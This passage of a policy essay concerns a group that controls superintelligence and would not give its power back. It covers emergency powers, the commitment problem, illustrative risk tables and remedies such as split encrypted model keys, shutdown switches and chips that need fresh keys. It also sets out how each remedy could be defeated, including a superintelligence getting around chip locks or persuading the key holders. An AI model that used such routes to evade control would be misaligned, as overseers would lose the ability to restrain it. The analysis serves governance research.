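Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the risk was normally 4% a year, it would rise to 7%. Neither study proves that emergency powers caused the harm. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy may be quicker to declare emergencies, and the crises that lead to emergencies can damage democracy on their own. Still, the findings suggest that emergency powers are dangerous even where courts, elections and an independent army remain. A group controlling superintelligence might not face those checks.

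A time limit is a weaker check when the holder of the power can extend it. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents of both parties have kept renewing it for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but if the president vetoes that, it needs two-thirds of both houses to override him.

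### The commitment problem

A group strong enough to end the danger would also be strong enough to keep its power. Before it acts, it needs allies, so it has a reason to promise that it will step down. Afterwards nobody can punish it for breaking that promise, and giving power back would be, as MacAskill and Hadshar put it, "the project's choice". Economists call this a commitment problem, and it affects sincere people too. The group would decide whether the danger had passed, and it would lose its power if it decided that it had. Each year it could find some reason why nobody else was ready to take over.

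Power might also make the group worse at choosing. MacAskill told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in February 2026 that people with total power are less likely to reflect on their values well, because good reflection tends to come from dealing with others. Wiblin added that people who gain influence stop hearing the objections that would improve their ideas.

Even if every founding member were certain to keep the promise, they could die, lose an internal struggle or have a government seize their technology. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that power passes to people who will not step down. The chance of this happening within 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

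| Years before the handover | 0.5% risk a year | 2% risk a year | 5% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 92% |

These rates are invented, and a real one would change over time, but they show how low the yearly risk would have to be during a long reflection under one group. To keep the total risk below 10% over 10,000 years, the yearly risk could be no more than about one in 95,000.

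The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar worry. It expects the first AGIs to follow orders, and hopes that their owners will use them to stop others and then quickly launch an AI with good values of its own, before a sociopath takes over. Nobody could then inherit the power. But a commenter points out that if the AI's values were wrong, people could do little about it.

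Waiting makes the handover safer but raises the chance that bad successors take over the group first. Suppose an immediate handover has a 30% chance of going disastrously wrong, every five years of preparation halves that chance, and the risk of bad successors is 2% a year. The total chance of failure is then 30% if the group hands over at once, 23% after five years and 34% after twenty, so waiting twenty years would be worse than not waiting at all.

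### Which limits would survive a change of mind

| Remedy | How the group's power ends | How the group could defeat it | Would it survive a change of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The group leaves on an agreed date | Stay, or arrange a renewal | No |
| Outside appointment | Outsiders choose who holds power and who comes next | Ignore them | Only while it needs them |
| Split control | Partners withhold consent that the group needs | Persuade enough partners, or seize what they hold | Yes, unless enough partners give in |
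| Technical lapse | Equipment stops working without fresh keys from outsiders | Remove the lock or build new equipment | Until it manages to do so |

Forethought's draft combines several of these. Each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted AI model, so that nobody could unlock it unless six of them agreed. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut them down. But encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, because a country that controls the building might copy the model while it is in use. And if any founder could use the switches alone, one nervous government could end the protection by mistake.

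MacAskill is right that a coalition is safer because even five democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian, but how much safer depends on how many members would have to go wrong for the group to keep its power. Suppose each founder independently has a 33% chance of coming under leaders who want to keep the power for good. Under the draft, the United States can block a replacement treaty by itself, so the risk that the group never gives up its power stays at 33%. If the project's authority instead ended automatically unless the founders renewed it under the rule for major decisions, the United States would need at least five of the other eight to agree, and the risk would fall to about 3%. The real figure would be higher, because allies who face the same crisis and take advice from the same AI would tend to change their minds together.

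Automatic expiry would let four reluctant founders end the enforcement while the danger remained. Short renewals would make refusing less tempting, because each government would be committing to one more year rather than twenty.

A group that no longer cared about treaties could ignore an expiry date written into one. It would find it harder to ignore chips that stopped working each month unless several countries supplied new keys. Those chips would restrain a group with a limited AI and no chip factories for perhaps several years. A group with a superintelligence might get around the lock much sooner, or might persuade the people who held the keys to supply them.

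These limits, like the group's other duties, have to be in place before the group gains its lead. MacAskill (2026) proposes in *Idea* that the United States pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention once experts confirm that AI progress has crossed an agreed threshold. A month is very little time to agree on how to govern the world, but the governments would be negotiating while they could still refuse.
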